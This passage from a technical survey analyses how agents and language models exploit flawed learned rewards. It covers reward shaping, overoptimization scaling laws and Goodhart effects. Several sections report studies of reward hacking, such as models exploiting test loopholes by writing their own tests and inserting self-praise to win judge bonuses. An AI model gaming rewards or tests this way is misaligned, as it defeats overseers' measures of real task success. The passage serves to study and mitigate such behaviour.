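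Ng and colleagues also proved the converse, that a shaping reward which depends on the transition but does not have this form will change the best policy in some environment. A particular bonus may do no harm in a particular task, but no one can guarantee that without knowing the task's dynamics.

### Where the guarantee stops

In episodes that end, the term $\gamma^T\Phi(s_T)$ no longer vanishes, and the agent can influence it by choosing where to finish. *Reward Shaping in Episodic Reinforcement Learning* (Grześ, 2017) gives an example with two final states. One has a task reward of 0 and a potential of 1,000, and the other has a task reward of 100 and a potential of 10. From a neighbouring state with potential 0, the shaped rewards are $1000\gamma$ and $100 + 10\gamma$, so the agent prefers the final state with no task reward whenever $\gamma$ exceeds $10/99$, or about 0.1. A learned scorer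 that overrates a bad final state would create the same incentive.

The remedy is to set the potential to zero wherever an episode ends, including when a time limit cuts it off, whatever state the agent is in. The last step then cancels whatever the agent has gained from shaping. Grześ had earlier proposed dropping the shaping reward on the last step instead, but that leaves $\gamma^{T-1}\Phi(s_{T-1})$ in the sum, which only moves the problem back by one state.

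The theorem also covers only which policies are best, and a training run may stop long before it finds one. Wiewiora's *Potential-Based Shaping and Q-Value Initialization are Equivalent* shows that, for several learning algorithms, shaping with a potential produces the same updates as starting the agent with different estimates of its future reward. A false positive in the potential therefore acts like an initial overestimate. The robot goes to the overrated state and has to learn from experience that it doesn't lead to the reward it expected. In the example, a robot that has seen only its first ten steps in that state is still ahead by 0.17. Knox adds that people often overlook the theorem's assumptions, such as that the learner keeps a separate value for each state in a table, which neural networks don't do.

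Ng and colleagues suggested that a state's value under the best policy would make a good potential, but anyone who knows that value has already solved the task. *Bootstrapped Reward Shaping* (Adamczyk, Makarenko and colleagues, 2025) uses the agent's current estimate of that value, multiplied by a weight, so no scorer is necessary. Its convergence proof covers weights below $(1-\gamma)/(1+\gamma)$, which is less than 1 for any positive discount factor. The method seems useful, but the weight that worked best across 40 Atari games was about 2, which the proof does not cover.

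The main limit here is that potential-based shaping needs a task reward, because all it does is preserve the best policy under that reward. If the score is the only signal and enters as a potential, every policy has the same return and the agent has nothing to learn. If the score is both the reward and the potential, the best policy is the same as with the score alone, so the score's false positives still affect it. The same problem arises when the task reward comes from a learned success classifier, because shaping preserves the classifier's errors.

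Many projects do not separate shaping from the true reward. Knox reports on a review of 19 papers that applied reinforcement learning to driving, 13 of which used shaping. None of the eight shaped rewards that he and his co-authors could examine in full explicitly separated the two. These rewards were hand-written, but a developer who wants to use a scorer safely as a potential has to make the same separation.

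### Bonuses that depend on history

Many scores depend on more than the current state. A visual scorer may judge a whole video. A novelty bonus rewards an agent for reaching situations unlike those it has seen, so it depends on everything that happened earlier in training. Forbes and colleagues extend the theorem to potentials that depend on the full record of training, and show how to convert an existing bonus into this form. The bonus must not depend on the agent's future actions, which excludes some types of bonus.

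*BAMDP Shaping* (Lidayan, Dennis and Russell, 2024) describes the conversion as cancelling all of an episode's bonuses at its last step. In the running example, ten steps of bonuses in the false-positive state have a discounted value of 3.26 at the start. A penalty on the eleventh step would have to be 9.34 to cancel them, because discounting shrinks later amounts. Forbes and colleagues found that, in two simple grid worlds, their conversions kept the agent from settling on a worse policy, and some also sped up training.

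Proofs in this area need checking. According to Forbes and colleagues, Harutyunyan and colleagues published a conversion for arbitrary bonuses in 2015, and Behboudian and colleagues showed in 2022 that it protects only the first action of a trajectory. Behboudian and colleagues instead proposed fading the bonus to zero during training, which is safe in the end but also removes the guidance.

Lidayan and colleagues object to fully cancelling a bonus that represents information at the end of an episode, since what the agent has learned is still useful in the next one. They propose potentials that are bounded and never fall during training. Such a potential must eventually almost stop rising, and from then on it can hardly favour one policy over another. They prove that for any tolerance $\epsilon$, after some point in training, the best policy under the shaped reward is within $\epsilon$ of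 the truly best one.

The test used Mountain Car, a standard task in which a weak car in a valley has to back up one slope to gain momentum for the other. The task reward is −1 per step until the car reaches the flag. A plain bonus for distance from the valley floor got the car further up the slopes early on, but the car then learned to avoid the flag and keep collecting the bonus. Using the same distance as an ordinary potential was safe but did not help, possibly because the car lost reward each time it rolled back. When the potential was the greatest distance reached so far, smoothed over time, the car learned to reach the flag sooner and kept doing so.

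This suggests using the highest score the agent has ever received from a learned scorer as the potential, which Lidayan and colleagues did not test. A false positive would then raise the potential once, and repeating it would earn no further reward.

### A vision-language model as the potential

Müller and Kudenko (2026), in *Automating Potential-based Reward Shaping with Vision Language Model Guidance*, come closest to a direct comparison between a learned score as a bonus and as a potential. They show pairs of images from a simulated robot's training to a vision-language model, which takes images and text as input, and ask which image is closer to a goal described in words. They then fit a preference model $r_\psi$ to the answers with the Bradley-Terry formula and squeeze its output into a fixed range:

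$$\Phi(s) = 0.9\,\sigma(r_\psi(s)), \qquad \Phi = 0 \text{ in terminal states}$$

Here $\sigma$ is the logistic function, which maps any number to one between 0 and 1. The factor 0.9 keeps the potential below the goal reward of 1, so a step into a terminal goal still gives a positive reward after the agent's potential is subtracted. New labels are collected and the model is refitted throughout training, which earlier theory on changing potentials allows.

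They compare this with RL-VLM-F, an earlier method that uses such a preference model directly as the reward. To make the comparison fair, they add the simulator's task reward to RL-VLM-F's reward. The table shows five of their tasks, from the Meta-World and Franka Kitchen simulators, with five training runs for each method. Always picking the same image would be right 49.5% of the time.

| Task | Correct labels | Score as a potential | Score as a bonus |
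|---|---|---|---|
| Open microwave | 75% | Faster than task reward alone | Similar gain |
| Turn on top burner | 70% | Faster | Interfered with learning |
| Flip light switch | 60% | Faster | Interfered with learning |
| Press button | 59% | Faster, even than a hand-written reward | Interfered with learning |
| Open window | 55% | Faster | Similar gain |

Label accuracy does not predict where the bonus fails. The bonus did well with 55% correct labels and badly with 70%, presumably because its effect depends on which states the model overrates and whether the robot can stay in them. The potential never did worse than the task reward alone. On two further tasks, opening a drawer and opening a door, it helped slightly even though the labels were no better than chance.

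That last result is a reason for some caution about the others, because labels at chance level give the robot little information about where to go. In another experiment, Müller and Kudenko replaced the vision-language model with labels computed from the simulator and flipped a chosen share of them. With every label wrong, the agent started more slowly but still learned the task, and eventually did better than with the task reward alone. They suggest that the shaping makes the agent explore more, whether or not it points towards the goal. If so, some of the gain in the table may also come from extra exploration. The protection against wrong labels looks solid, but it depends on a simulator that can detect when the microwave is open.

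### Rewards written by a language model

Language models can also write the shaping reward as a program, which need not take the form of a potential. In *When LLM Reward Design Fails*, Wang, Tang and colleagues (2026) gave Claude Haiku 4.5 a task description, had it write a reward function in Python, and trained an agent on that function. Although the program is not a trained scorer, its mistakes enter the reward in the same way as a scorer's.

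In one grid world, the agent has to find a key, unlock a door and reach a goal. One of the generated functions added 0.02 for every step forward. The agent walked in circles and succeeded about 5% of the time. With the discount factor of 0.99 that Wang and colleagues used, moving forward at every step would earn a discounted total of up to 2, about twice the usual reward for reaching the goal. A potential set to zero at the end of each episode would not have favoured walking in circles, because the total discounted shaping reward from a given start is then the same for every policy.

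Unprotected rewards can still be very helpful. Over ten runs on this task, average success rose from 2.3% without shaping to 58.3% with functions written in a single attempt, though results varied widely, with a standard deviation of 47 points. But on a lava-crossing task, the generated rewards lowered success from 64.4% to 38.2%. When Wang and colleagues trained agents with five of the functions from the key-and-door task, using five random seeds for each, the choice of function accounted for an estimated 96% of the variation.

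They then let the language model revise its function after short trial runs. The feedback included a warning if the shaped reward was high but the success rate was low. Success on the key-and-door task rose to 97.6%, but much of the improvement seems to come from advice about common mistakes. When the first attempt received the same advice, the gain from revising varied across three language models and two tasks, and none of the six differences was statistically significant after correction for multiple comparisons.

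The warning also needs a measure of success that is independent of the shaped reward. Two simulated running tasks had no such measure, and the program recorded every attempt as a failure. The warning therefore appeared in every round, and the language model kept removing parts of the reward that had been working.

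## Which behaviours optimisation makes more frequent

The examples so far were about which policy earns the most reward. Real training starts from a policy that already does something, such as a robot policy copied from demonstrations, and usually moves only a limited distance from it. So it also matters how much more frequent each kind of behaviour becomes during training. When the score is the whole reward and every trajectory gets a single score, a short formula gives these frequencies.

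### The reference policy, reweighted

Developers often charge the agent for moving away from its starting point $\pi_{\text{ref}}$, called the reference policy, and usually measure the distance by the Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence:

$$\mathrm{KL}(\pi \,\|\, \pi_{\text{ref}}) = \mathbb{E}_{\tau\sim\pi}\left[\log\frac{\pi(\tau)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(\tau)}\right]$$

This is zero when the two policies are identical, and it grows as the trained policy favours trajectories that the reference policy rarely produces. Its unit is the nat. A policy that keeps only one in a hundred of the reference policy's trajectories, in their old proportions, is 4.6 nats away. Training then maximises

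$$J(\pi) = \mathbb{E}_{\tau\sim\pi}[\hat r(\tau)] - \beta\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi\,\|\,\pi_{\text{ref}}),$$

where $\beta$ is the price of moving away. A low $\beta$ means strong optimisation pressure. The best policy is the reference policy with every trajectory reweighted by an exponential of its score:

$$\pi_\beta(\tau) = \frac{1}{Z}\,\pi_{\text{ref}}(\tau)\,e^{\hat r(\tau)/\beta}$$

The constant $Z$ makes the probabilities add up to 1. The proof in Dymetman (2026), in *Exponential families from a single KL identity*, needs only the fact that a KL divergence is never negative, and is zero only between identical distributions. Taking logarithms of the formula and solving for the score gives $\hat r = \beta\log(\pi_\beta/\pi_{\text{ref}}) + \beta\log Z$. Putting this into $J$ cancels $\pi_{\text{ref}}$ and leaves

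$$J(\pi) = \beta\log Z - \beta\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi\,\|\,\pi_\beta).$$

Only the last term depends on $\pi$, and it is zero exactly when $\pi$ equals $\pi_\beta$. Physicists call this weighting the Boltzmann distribution. Control theorists were using it by the 2000s, and according to Dymetman, researchers who fine-tune language models largely rediscovered it.

The formula is easiest to use as a ratio. If trajectory $a$ scores $d$ higher than trajectory $b$, training multiplies the odds of $a$ over $b$ by $e^{d/\beta}$. A difference of 0.1 multiplies the odds by 1.2 at $\beta = 0.5$ and by 7.4 at $\beta = 0.05$. Adding a constant to every score doesn't change this ratio, so it doesn't matter that preference comparisons leave such a constant undetermined. Doubling every score, however, has the same effect as halving $\beta$, so a value of $\beta$ is hard to interpret without knowing the scale of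 the scores.

### Weak and strong pressure

Now group the trajectories into classes, such as successes, false positives and plain failures. Differentiating the formula shows how the share $p_\beta(c)$ of a class $c$ responds to a little more pressure:

$$\frac{\partial \log p_\beta(c)}{\partial(1/\beta)} = \mathbb{E}_{\pi_\beta}[\hat r \mid c] - \mathbb{E}_{\pi_\beta}[\hat r]$$

The right-hand side is the average score of the class minus the average score of everything the policy currently does. Under weak optimisation pressure, the policy is still close to the reference policy, so a class becomes more frequent exactly when its average score among the reference policy's attempts exceeds the average over all those attempts. *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia, 2026) derived this condition for language models that agree with a user's false beliefs, and *CriticHack*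 applies it to robots.

A false positive therefore only has to outscore the average attempt to spread, even if real successes score higher. That average is low when most of the starting policy's attempts are clumsy, low-scoring failures.

A class of outcomes becomes more frequent only if it scores higher than the average of the outcomes it can replace. Suppose a robot always stacks some cube, and training can change only which cube it picks up. Wrong stacks can then replace right stacks but not failures to stack any cube, so they become more frequent only if they score higher than right stacks.

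Under strong optimisation pressure, the mean score of a class of responses matters less than its highest scores. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) notes that as $\beta$ approaches zero, all the probability ends up on the highest-scoring responses that the reference policy can produce. A class can even become less frequent at first and dominate later. Shapira and colleagues point out that a few rare responses with extremely high scores can reverse the direction of the change.

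### An example with four outcomes

Suppose the reference policy's attempts fall into four groups. Successes make up 20% of attempts and score 0.7. Ordinary false positives make up 9% and score 0.6, while extreme false positives make up 1% and score 1.0. Plain failures make up the remaining 70% and score 0.2. The mean score is 0.344.

At $\beta = 0.2$, the group of successes has weight $0.20 \times e^{0.7/0.2} = 6.62$. The other groups have weights 1.81, 1.48 and 1.90, in the order above, so successes make up $6.62/11.82$, or 56%, of the total. The same calculation at other values of $\beta$ gives the rest of the table.

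| $\beta$ | Successes | All false positives | Extreme ones alone | Plain failures | Mean score | KL (nats) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reference policy | 20% | 10% | 1% | 70% | 0.34 | 0 |
| 0.5 | 36% | 17% | 3% | 47% | 0.46 | 0.12 |
| 0.2 | 56% | 28% | 13% | 16% | 0.64 | 0.74 |
| 0.1 | 46% | 53% | 46% | 1% | 0.82 | 2.07 |
| 0.05 | 5% | 95% | 95% | under 0.1% | 0.98 | 4.25 |

Down to $\beta = 0.2$, training makes the robot or chatbot do its job nearly three times as often as before, but false positives also become nearly three times as frequent. Both replace plain failures. Someone who tracks only the success rate will not notice the rise in false positives. Whether the result is acceptable depends on what the false positives do. A plain failure may change nothing, whereas a false positive may mean that the robot has opened the wrong drawer.

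The success rate peaks at about 58%, near $\beta = 0.16$. Its derivative is zero there because the policy's mean score has reached 0.7, the score of a success, and further optimisation makes successes less frequent. Even if optimisation stops at the peak, a third of all attempts are false positives.

The extreme false positives entirely determine what happens afterwards. They start out 20 times rarer than successes but score 0.3 higher, so the two become equally common at $\beta = 0.3/\log 20$, almost exactly 0.1. Without that 1%, the success rate at $\beta = 0.05$ would be 94% instead of 5%, because strong pressure also reduces the ordinary false positives that weak pressure made more frequent. A developer who found only ordinary false positives in a sample of attempts might reasonably conclude that more training would help.

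### Training has to find a false positive first

The formula assumes that training takes every possible trajectory into account, but in practice the algorithm samples only some of them. It makes sampled trajectories with high scores more likely and those with low scores less likely. A false positive that is never sampled gets no direct reinforcement, however high it would have scored.

If a behaviour has probability $p$ per attempt, the chance of seeing it at least once in $n$ attempts is $1-(1-p)^n$. *CriticHack* trained its robot policies on 5,040 attempts each. A behaviour with a constant probability of one in 10,000 would have a 40% chance of appearing in such a run, so two otherwise identical runs could easily end differently. In practice the probability changes during training, because updates made for other reasons can move the policy closer to the behaviour or further from it.

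The initial rate of exploitation is a poor guide to when exploitation takes over, partly because the number of answers sampled per problem also matters. *SimHack* (Deng, Bie and Ponomareva, 2026) collected 325 training runs in which small language models solved programming problems. The tests had loopholes; in one version, the model could write the function that was supposed to test its code. These loopholes are flaws in a test program rather than errors of a learned scorer, but models find both in the same way during training. Some models that used the loophole more often at the start took longer to use it in half of their answers. Sampling more answers per problem could make this happen sooner, presumably because a rare exploit is then more likely to appear among them.

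The alternatives in the same sample also matter. These runs used group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), an algorithm that compares each answer with other answers to the same problem. The size of the push is

$$A = \frac{\text{reward} - \text{group mean}}{\text{group standard deviation}}.$$

Code that compiled earned a reward of 0.5, and passing the real tests or using the loophole added 3. Suppose one of 16 answers uses the loophole and the other 15 compile but fail. The loophole answer's advantage (its reward minus the group mean, divided by the group's standard deviation) is then 3.9. If seven of the other answers are correct instead, its advantage is only 1.0. Exploits therefore get the most reinforcement on problems that the model can't yet solve without them.

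Training on easy problems before hard ones is common practice, but it made the exploit take over sooner than many other orders did. Deng and colleagues suggest that this order concentrates hard problems late in training, when few correct answers are then left to compete with the exploit. Training only on easy problems had the opposite effect in the coding experiments of *Designing Effective Monitor-Based Interventions for Mitigating Reward Hacking During RL* (2026), slowing exploitation and reducing its final level. Doubling the length of these runs from 400 to 800 steps left the average rate of exploitation unchanged, so longer training does not always increase it.

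Wang, Hao and colleagues (2026), in *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, distinguished discovering a flaw from exploiting it. They trained a 4-billion-parameter language model on a judge's grades and added a bonus of 0.5 whenever a reply had an irrelevant feature: certain words, a particular format, phrases of blessing, or praise for the reply itself. Because the bonus was always the same size, its size cannot explain differences between runs.

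On an instruction-following dataset, the agent began exploiting the favoured words around step 116, the format around step 301 and self-praise around step 478. Before any exploitation began, replies with the favoured words were slightly more likely than others to do the task well, while replies with self-praise were less likely to. One would expect this order from the reweighting formula, because a feature that tends to come with worse replies loses part of its bonus. No exploitation appeared in two of the eight combinations of dataset and feature. Wang and colleagues think the features were too rare there, and that the agent might have found them with much longer training, but they didn't test this.

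The model's ability to produce a feature limited how much it exploited that feature after discovering it. When directly asked to produce each feature, the model produced the words every time but the format in only 66% of attempts. The format was also the only feature whose use did not surge once exploitation had begun.

A training run that doesn't exploit a flaw is weak evidence that the flaw is absent. *Reward-Adaptive Iterative Discovery* (2026) used reinforcement learning to look for exploits in the goalkeeper of an ice hockey video game. Twenty independent runs, rewarded for scoring goals, kept finding the same few tricks. Nine ended with a snapshot and eleven with a backhand, all from similar positions. Developers would have had to fix the goalkeeper or change the reward before they could find others.

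### More capable agents

A more capable agent can carry out more behaviours, including exploits that a weaker one would never find. Pan, Bhatia and Steinhardt (2022) made the first systematic study of this in *The Effects of Reward Misspecification*. They built four environments with flawed rewards and varied the agent's model size, action precision, observation noise and training time. More capable agents often earned more of the flawed reward and less of the true one. In some cases the true reward fell sharply once capability passed a threshold, which Pan and colleagues call a phase transition.

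*Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking* (2022) reports that optimising the flawed reward led to exploitation in only five of its nine settings. The rewards were hand-made, not learned.

Such a sudden shift could happen in at least two ways. An agent may be unable to perform the exploit until it reaches a certain level of skill, after which training can reinforce the exploit quickly. The exponential can also produce a rapid shift without any new skill. In the four-outcome example, halving $\beta$ from 0.2 to 0.1 raises the extreme false positives from 13% to 46%, and halving it again raises them to 95%.

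Later results for language models are mixed. *Countdown-Code* (2026) trained three models in an environment with a loophole and tested them on separate programming problems. The rate of exploitation in one of them, Qwen3-8B, rose from 3% before reinforcement learning to 17% afterwards. The paper concludes that larger models and those specialised in code are more vulnerable. These results do not support the claim about size, since all three models have 7 or 8 billion parameters and the largest had a lower rate than a 7-billion-parameter model that reached 38%.

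*SpecBench* (2026) found the opposite relation between capability and exploitation in coding agents. It measured the gap between agents' results on tests they could see and their results on hidden tests. Nearly all models did well on the visible tests, but those with more general knowledge had smaller gaps, though even the strongest still had one. The study compares different models rather than following one through training, so it doesn't directly refute Pan and colleagues. Greater capability probably makes honest solutions easier to find as well as exploits, so a stronger agent may exploit less when it can find an honest solution that scores at least as well.

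### Where the formula is only approximate

The formula describes the best possible policy, but training adjusts a neural network with limited parameters, so changing its behaviour in one situation also affects its behaviour in others. In the programming runs of Deng and colleagues, reinforcing an exploit on one problem could make it more common on other problems, including ones where it had been rare. The usual algorithms also only approach the optimum. Shapira and colleagues expect the formula to match the trained policy closely when the network is flexible enough and training has nearly converged, but many developers stop training well before that point.

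In tasks with many steps, the agent chooses actions, not whole trajectories. A robot can't make a dropped cube more likely to bounce onto its block merely because that would score well. As *Logarithmic Regret for Online KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning* (2025) shows, the optimum then reweights each action by the exponential of its expected future value, penalties included. For text the two versions agree, because nothing random happens between one word and the next. *Taming Imperfect Process Verifiers* (2025) gives the value of an unfinished reply as

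$$V = \beta\log \mathbb{E}_{\pi_{\text{ref}}}\left[e^{\hat r/\beta}\right],$$

where the average is over the ways in which the reference policy might complete it. Suppose an opening leads to an extreme false positive with a score of 1.0 in 1% of cases and otherwise to a failure with a score of 0.2. At $\beta = 0.5$ its value is 0.22, close to the plain average. At $\beta = 0.05$ it is 0.77, so the opening is worth more than one that guarantees a success with a score of 0.7.

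Reweighting also can't add new behaviours, because anything the reference policy never does keeps a probability of zero. Real fine-tuning, however, changes the network and can produce new movements or phrasings. *CriticHack* therefore treats the formula as a first approximation when training changes the whole policy. In its robot tests, the predictions were more accurate about the direction of a change than about its size.

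These predictions also rely on a finite sample of the starting policy's attempts. Like a scorer's test set, this sample can easily miss rare, high-scoring outcomes, which may matter most under strong optimisation pressure.

The formula applies separately to each prompt or starting scene, so averages over many of them can mislead. Suppose false positives occur only on easy prompts, where they score 0.7 and other replies score 0.8, while all replies to hard prompts score 0.2. The false positives score well above the overall average, but training makes them rarer because they score below other replies to the same prompts.

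The opposite problem arises when the policy can't treat the situations separately. The stacking robot in *CriticHack* mostly chose a cube by its position, whatever the colour of the wrong cube. The scorer rated the wrong cube's position higher for one colour and the right cube's position higher for the other. Applied to each colour separately, the formula predicts more wrong stacks with the first. But training could only adjust the robot's choice of position for both colours together, and the scorer rated the right cube's position higher on average, so training removed the wrong stacks with both colours.

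## How the loss grows with optimisation pressure

In the four-outcome example, the success rate peaked at 58% and then collapsed, but different scores could have moved or removed the peak. A developer with a real scorer would want to know whether the success rate peaks and, if so, how much optimisation it takes to get there.

### Scorers that are safe at any pressure

*Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking* gives the strictest answer. Take a set of policies, and write $\hat J$ for a policy's average return by the score and $J^*$ for its average true return, as before. The paper calls the score and the true reward hackable if the set contains two policies $\pi$ and $\pi'$ with

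$$\hat J(\pi) < \hat J(\pi') \quad\text{and}\quad J^*(\pi) > J^*(\pi').$$

A scorer is unhackable if moving to a policy with a higher average score can never lower the true reward.

Suppose a robot should clean an attic, a bedroom and a kitchen, each worth 1. A score that counts only the attic is hackable, because it ranks cleaning the attic above cleaning the other two rooms. A score that counts the attic and the bedroom is unhackable, provided the robot always makes the same choice of rooms.

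This safety disappears if the robot can act at random. A policy of cleaning only the attic scores 1, and its true reward is also 1. A policy of always cleaning the kitchen and cleaning the bedroom nine times in ten scores 0.9, but its true reward is 1.9.

The same thing happens in every environment with finitely many states and actions. Among all policies, including random ones, a scorer is unhackable only if it ranks them exactly as the true reward does, or if one of the two rewards is the same for every policy. The proof is easiest if a policy can choose between other policies at random at the start and then follow the chosen one throughout. Suppose the pair is unhackable and neither reward is the same for every policy. Then some policy is best under both rewards and some policy is worst under both. Let $\pi_\lambda$ follow the best one with probability $\lambda$ and the worst one otherwise,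 so that its average score and average true reward both rise linearly with $\lambda$. Any other policy $\pi$ then has the same score as some mixture $\pi_\alpha$ and the same true reward as some mixture $\pi_\beta$. If $\alpha$ is smaller than $\beta$, a mixture between them has a higher score than $\pi$ and a lower true reward, which makes the pair hackable. The reverse argument applies if $\alpha$ is larger. So $\alpha$ must equal $\beta$ for every policy, and the two rewards give the same ranking.

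Considering only policies with nearly the best score doesn't help, because the set still allows small random changes to a policy. But any finite set of policies has an unhackable scorer that is neither constant nor equivalent to the true reward.

The theorem supports the paper's claim that learned rewards are almost certainly hackable, but the conclusion that they therefore "cannot be safely optimized" is too strong. The definition of hackability does not depend on how much true reward is at stake or whether training would reach the two policies being compared. It also counts policies with a low score and a high true reward, though an agent learning to wash dishes is unlikely to find a solution to climate change. The paper itself says that hackability is far from a guarantee of hacking, so estimating the size of the loss requires measurement or stronger assumptions.

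### The first measured curves

Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, made the measurements that most later work starts from. Human judgements are too expensive to collect at every stage of training, so they used a reward model with 6 billion parameters, the gold scorer, instead. They had it label 100,000 pairs of replies and trained smaller scorers, with 3 million to 3 billion parameters, on 90,000 of them. They then optimised a language model against each smaller scorer and tracked how the gold scorer rated the model's replies.

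They optimised in two ways. In best-of-$n$ sampling, the model writes $n$ replies and the scorer picks the one it rates highest. This moves the policy by $\log n - (n-1)/n$ nats, or 5.9 nats for $n = 1{,}000$. The other way was ordinary reinforcement learning. With $d = \sqrt{\mathrm{KL}}$, the gold score relative to the starting policy followed

$$R_{\text{bon}}(d) = d(\alpha - \beta d), \qquad R_{\text{RL}}(d) = d(\alpha - \beta \log d),$$

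where each method has its own $\alpha$ and $\beta$. (This $\beta$ is a fitted constant, not the price of moving away from the reference policy.) The best-of-$n$ curve peaks at $d = \alpha/2\beta$ and is back at its starting level at twice that distance, which is four times the KL divergence. The curve for reinforcement learning falls more slowly after its peak, and gets back to its starting level at about 7.4 times the peak's KL divergence.

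Gao and colleagues found these formulas by trying several, and the second can't be right for very small $d$, where its slope is infinite. But they chose the best-of-$n$ formula using only data up to $n = 1{,}000$, and it correctly predicted the results up to $n = 60{,}000$.

Larger scorers had a smaller $\beta$, so the gold score peaked later and higher. For reinforcement learning, one value of $\alpha$ fitted all scorer sizes. More data also helped, but scorers of every size performed close to chance when trained on fewer than about 2,000 comparisons. Quadrupling the number of comparisons made a difference, but training four times on the same ones did not.

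Making the policy larger had less effect than one might expect from Pan and colleagues' results on capability. A policy with 6 billion parameters gained less than one with 1.2 billion because it started from a higher gold score, but both peaked at nearly the same KL divergence. The comparison covers only two sizes, so it is weak evidence.

KL divergence does not measure optimisation pressure on the same scale for different methods. Reinforcement learning needed a much larger divergence than best-of-$n$ for the same gain, because some changes to a policy increase the divergence without affecting the gold score or the small scorer's score. A limit of 6 nats may therefore be too loose for one method and needlessly tight for another. The two methods look much more alike on a plot of the gold score against the small scorer's score, although reinforcement learning then reaches a higher peak.

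The reinforcement learning formula also fits methods that train a policy directly on preferences, without a separate reward model. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) found that the formula's typical error for these methods was half that of a quadratic curve in the KL divergence. Wang, Tian and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models*, call the eventual decline in true reward a "structural guarantee". A formula fitted to particular scorers can't establish that, and under some assumptions about the scorer's errors the true reward never falls.

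### Four kinds of Goodhart effect

Goodhart's law is the principle that a measure stops being a good measure once it becomes a target. In 2018, David Manheim and Scott Garrabrant distinguished four mechanisms behind it, and two of them seem to explain most of the shape of Gao and colleagues' curves.

*Regressional* Goodhart needs nothing more than noise. *Embedded Agency* (2019) gives the example of picking basketball players by height alone. Tall players are better on average, but the tallest is probably not the best. If the score is the true reward plus independent noise, and both are normally distributed, the share of any gain in score that is real is

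$$\frac{\text{variance of the true reward}}{\text{variance of the true reward} + \text{variance of the noise}}.$$

When the true reward and the scorer's error have equal variances, half of the gain in score is a gain in true reward. The true reward therefore rises more slowly than the score but never falls, so regressional Goodhart cannot explain a peak in true reward.

*Extremal* Goodhart can make quality decline. Optimisation may push the policy into a range where the usual relation between score and quality no longer holds, as with the mug that went past its coaster and off the table. For text, a scorer may learn from ordinary replies that longer ones are better, and then give high scores to absurdly long ones. Gao and colleagues attribute the decline, and so most of $\beta$, to this mechanism, and the shortfall in $\alpha$ to regressional Goodhart. This interpretation is plausible, but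 they did not test it separately.

In *causal* Goodhart, the measure and the goal are related, but changing one does not change the other. Informative replies may be long and good, but padding a reply doesn't make it informative. *Adversarial* Goodhart, as *The Problem with Metrics is a Fundamental Problem for AI* (2020) summarises it, involves someone trying to game the measure. Gao and colleagues thought their models were too weak to do this and warned that their curves might not hold for models that could.

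### How much a given number of comparisons allows

Gao and colleagues found no clean formula for the effect of data. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting Scaling Laws for Reward Optimization*, derive one from a simple model. There is a large pool of possible replies, and their true rewards are independent draws from a normal distribution with standard deviation $\sigma$. Each reply suits a given prompt with probability $p$, which stands for the overlap between prompts. The developer has $M$ comparisons between replies and a KL budget of $K$ nats. The average gain in true reward over the reference policy, $\Delta$, then satisfies

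$$\Delta \le \sigma\sqrt{2\min\{K,\ \log(1+2pM)\}}.$$

Each term in the minimum has its own short proof. For the budget, start from a reference policy that picks replies without regard to reward, so the rewards it gets are normally distributed. A standard inequality about KL divergence then gives, for every positive number $t$,

$$\Delta \le \frac{K}{t} + \frac{t\sigma^2}{2}.$$

Choosing $t = \sqrt{2K}/\sigma$ makes the right-hand side as small as possible, namely $\sigma\sqrt{2K}$.

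The data limit the reward the policy can expect. $M$ comparisons involve at most $2M$ replies, of which on average at most $2pM$ suit the prompt. The comparisons give no information about other replies, so the policy can expect only an average reward from those. It therefore can't do better than someone who knows the exact reward of every compared reply and picks the best suitable one. The largest of $m$ normal draws exceeds the mean by at most $\sigma\sqrt{2\log m}$ on average, and the 1 in the formula accounts for the option of picking a reply that nobody compared.

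If $p = 0.01$ and $M = 100{,}000$, then $2pM$ is 2,000, the data term is $\log 2{,}001 = 7.6$ nats, and the bound is $3.9\sigma$.

| KL budget | Bound with 100,000 comparisons | Bound with 1,000,000 comparisons |
|---|---|---|
| 2 nats | $2.0\sigma$ | $2.0\sigma$ |
| 5 nats | $3.2\sigma$ | $3.2\sigma$ |
| 7.6 nats | $3.9\sigma$ | $3.9\sigma$ |
| 20 nats | $3.9\sigma$ | $4.5\sigma$ |

Beyond 7.6 nats, a larger budget can't raise the bound without more data, and ten times as much data raises the bound only to $4.5\sigma$. Aouad and colleagues recommend letting the budget grow with $\log(pM)$.

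The bound is an upper limit, and the actual gain may be smaller. Aouad and colleagues also construct a dataset and a scorer whose gain comes within a factor of about $\sqrt 2$ of the bound when there is a great deal of data. With the numbers above, the leading term of their formula for that gain is only $1.7\sigma$.

The model also explains why gains level off, but not why they turn into losses. Its scorer gives each reply its expected true reward given the comparisons, so the scores are right on average for any policy that relies on those comparisons. Further optimisation against such a scorer eventually stops helping but never does harm. The decline in real curves must come from scorers that estimate true reward from their data less well than this ideal one.

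To test the formula, Aouad and colleagues used a gold scorer with 70 billion parameters and trained scorers with 0.6, 1.7 and 4 billion parameters on 600 to 300,000 comparisons. They generated 8,192 replies to each of 128 new prompts, applied either best-of-$n$ or the exponential reweighting from the previous section, and recorded the peak gold score as optimisation increased. For the smallest scorer with best-of-$n$ and error-free labels, a curve in $\sqrt{\log M}$ explained 99.2% of the variation in these peaks, compared with 80.3% for a curve in $\sqrt M$ and 57.1% for a straight line in $M$.

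The gain clearly grows very slowly with data, but the $\sqrt{\log M}$ form is less certain. A curve in plain $\log M$ explained 99.0%. The two are hard to tell apart because $\log M$ only doubles between 600 and 300,000 comparisons, and over that range a square root is almost a straight line. With error-free labels, the square root fit better for the larger scorers. With noisy labels, about a third of which differed from the error-free ones, the fits were looser, and plain $\log M$ fit slightly better for the smallest scorer.

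The experiment also tests the theorem only loosely. The test prompts were new, so none of the replies had appeared in a comparison, and a scorer that learned only about compared replies would have been useless. Real scorers generalise from one reply to another, which the model represents only crudely through $p$. The experiments also did not involve training a policy, because both methods only select among replies that the reference policy had already written.

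### The gold scorer is also a model

All of these curves show how far one model's score departs from another's. As the reference, Gao and colleagues used a reward model from the same GPT-3 family as the scorers under test, Aouad and colleagues used a larger reward model from a different family, and the work on direct alignment used GPT-4's preferences.

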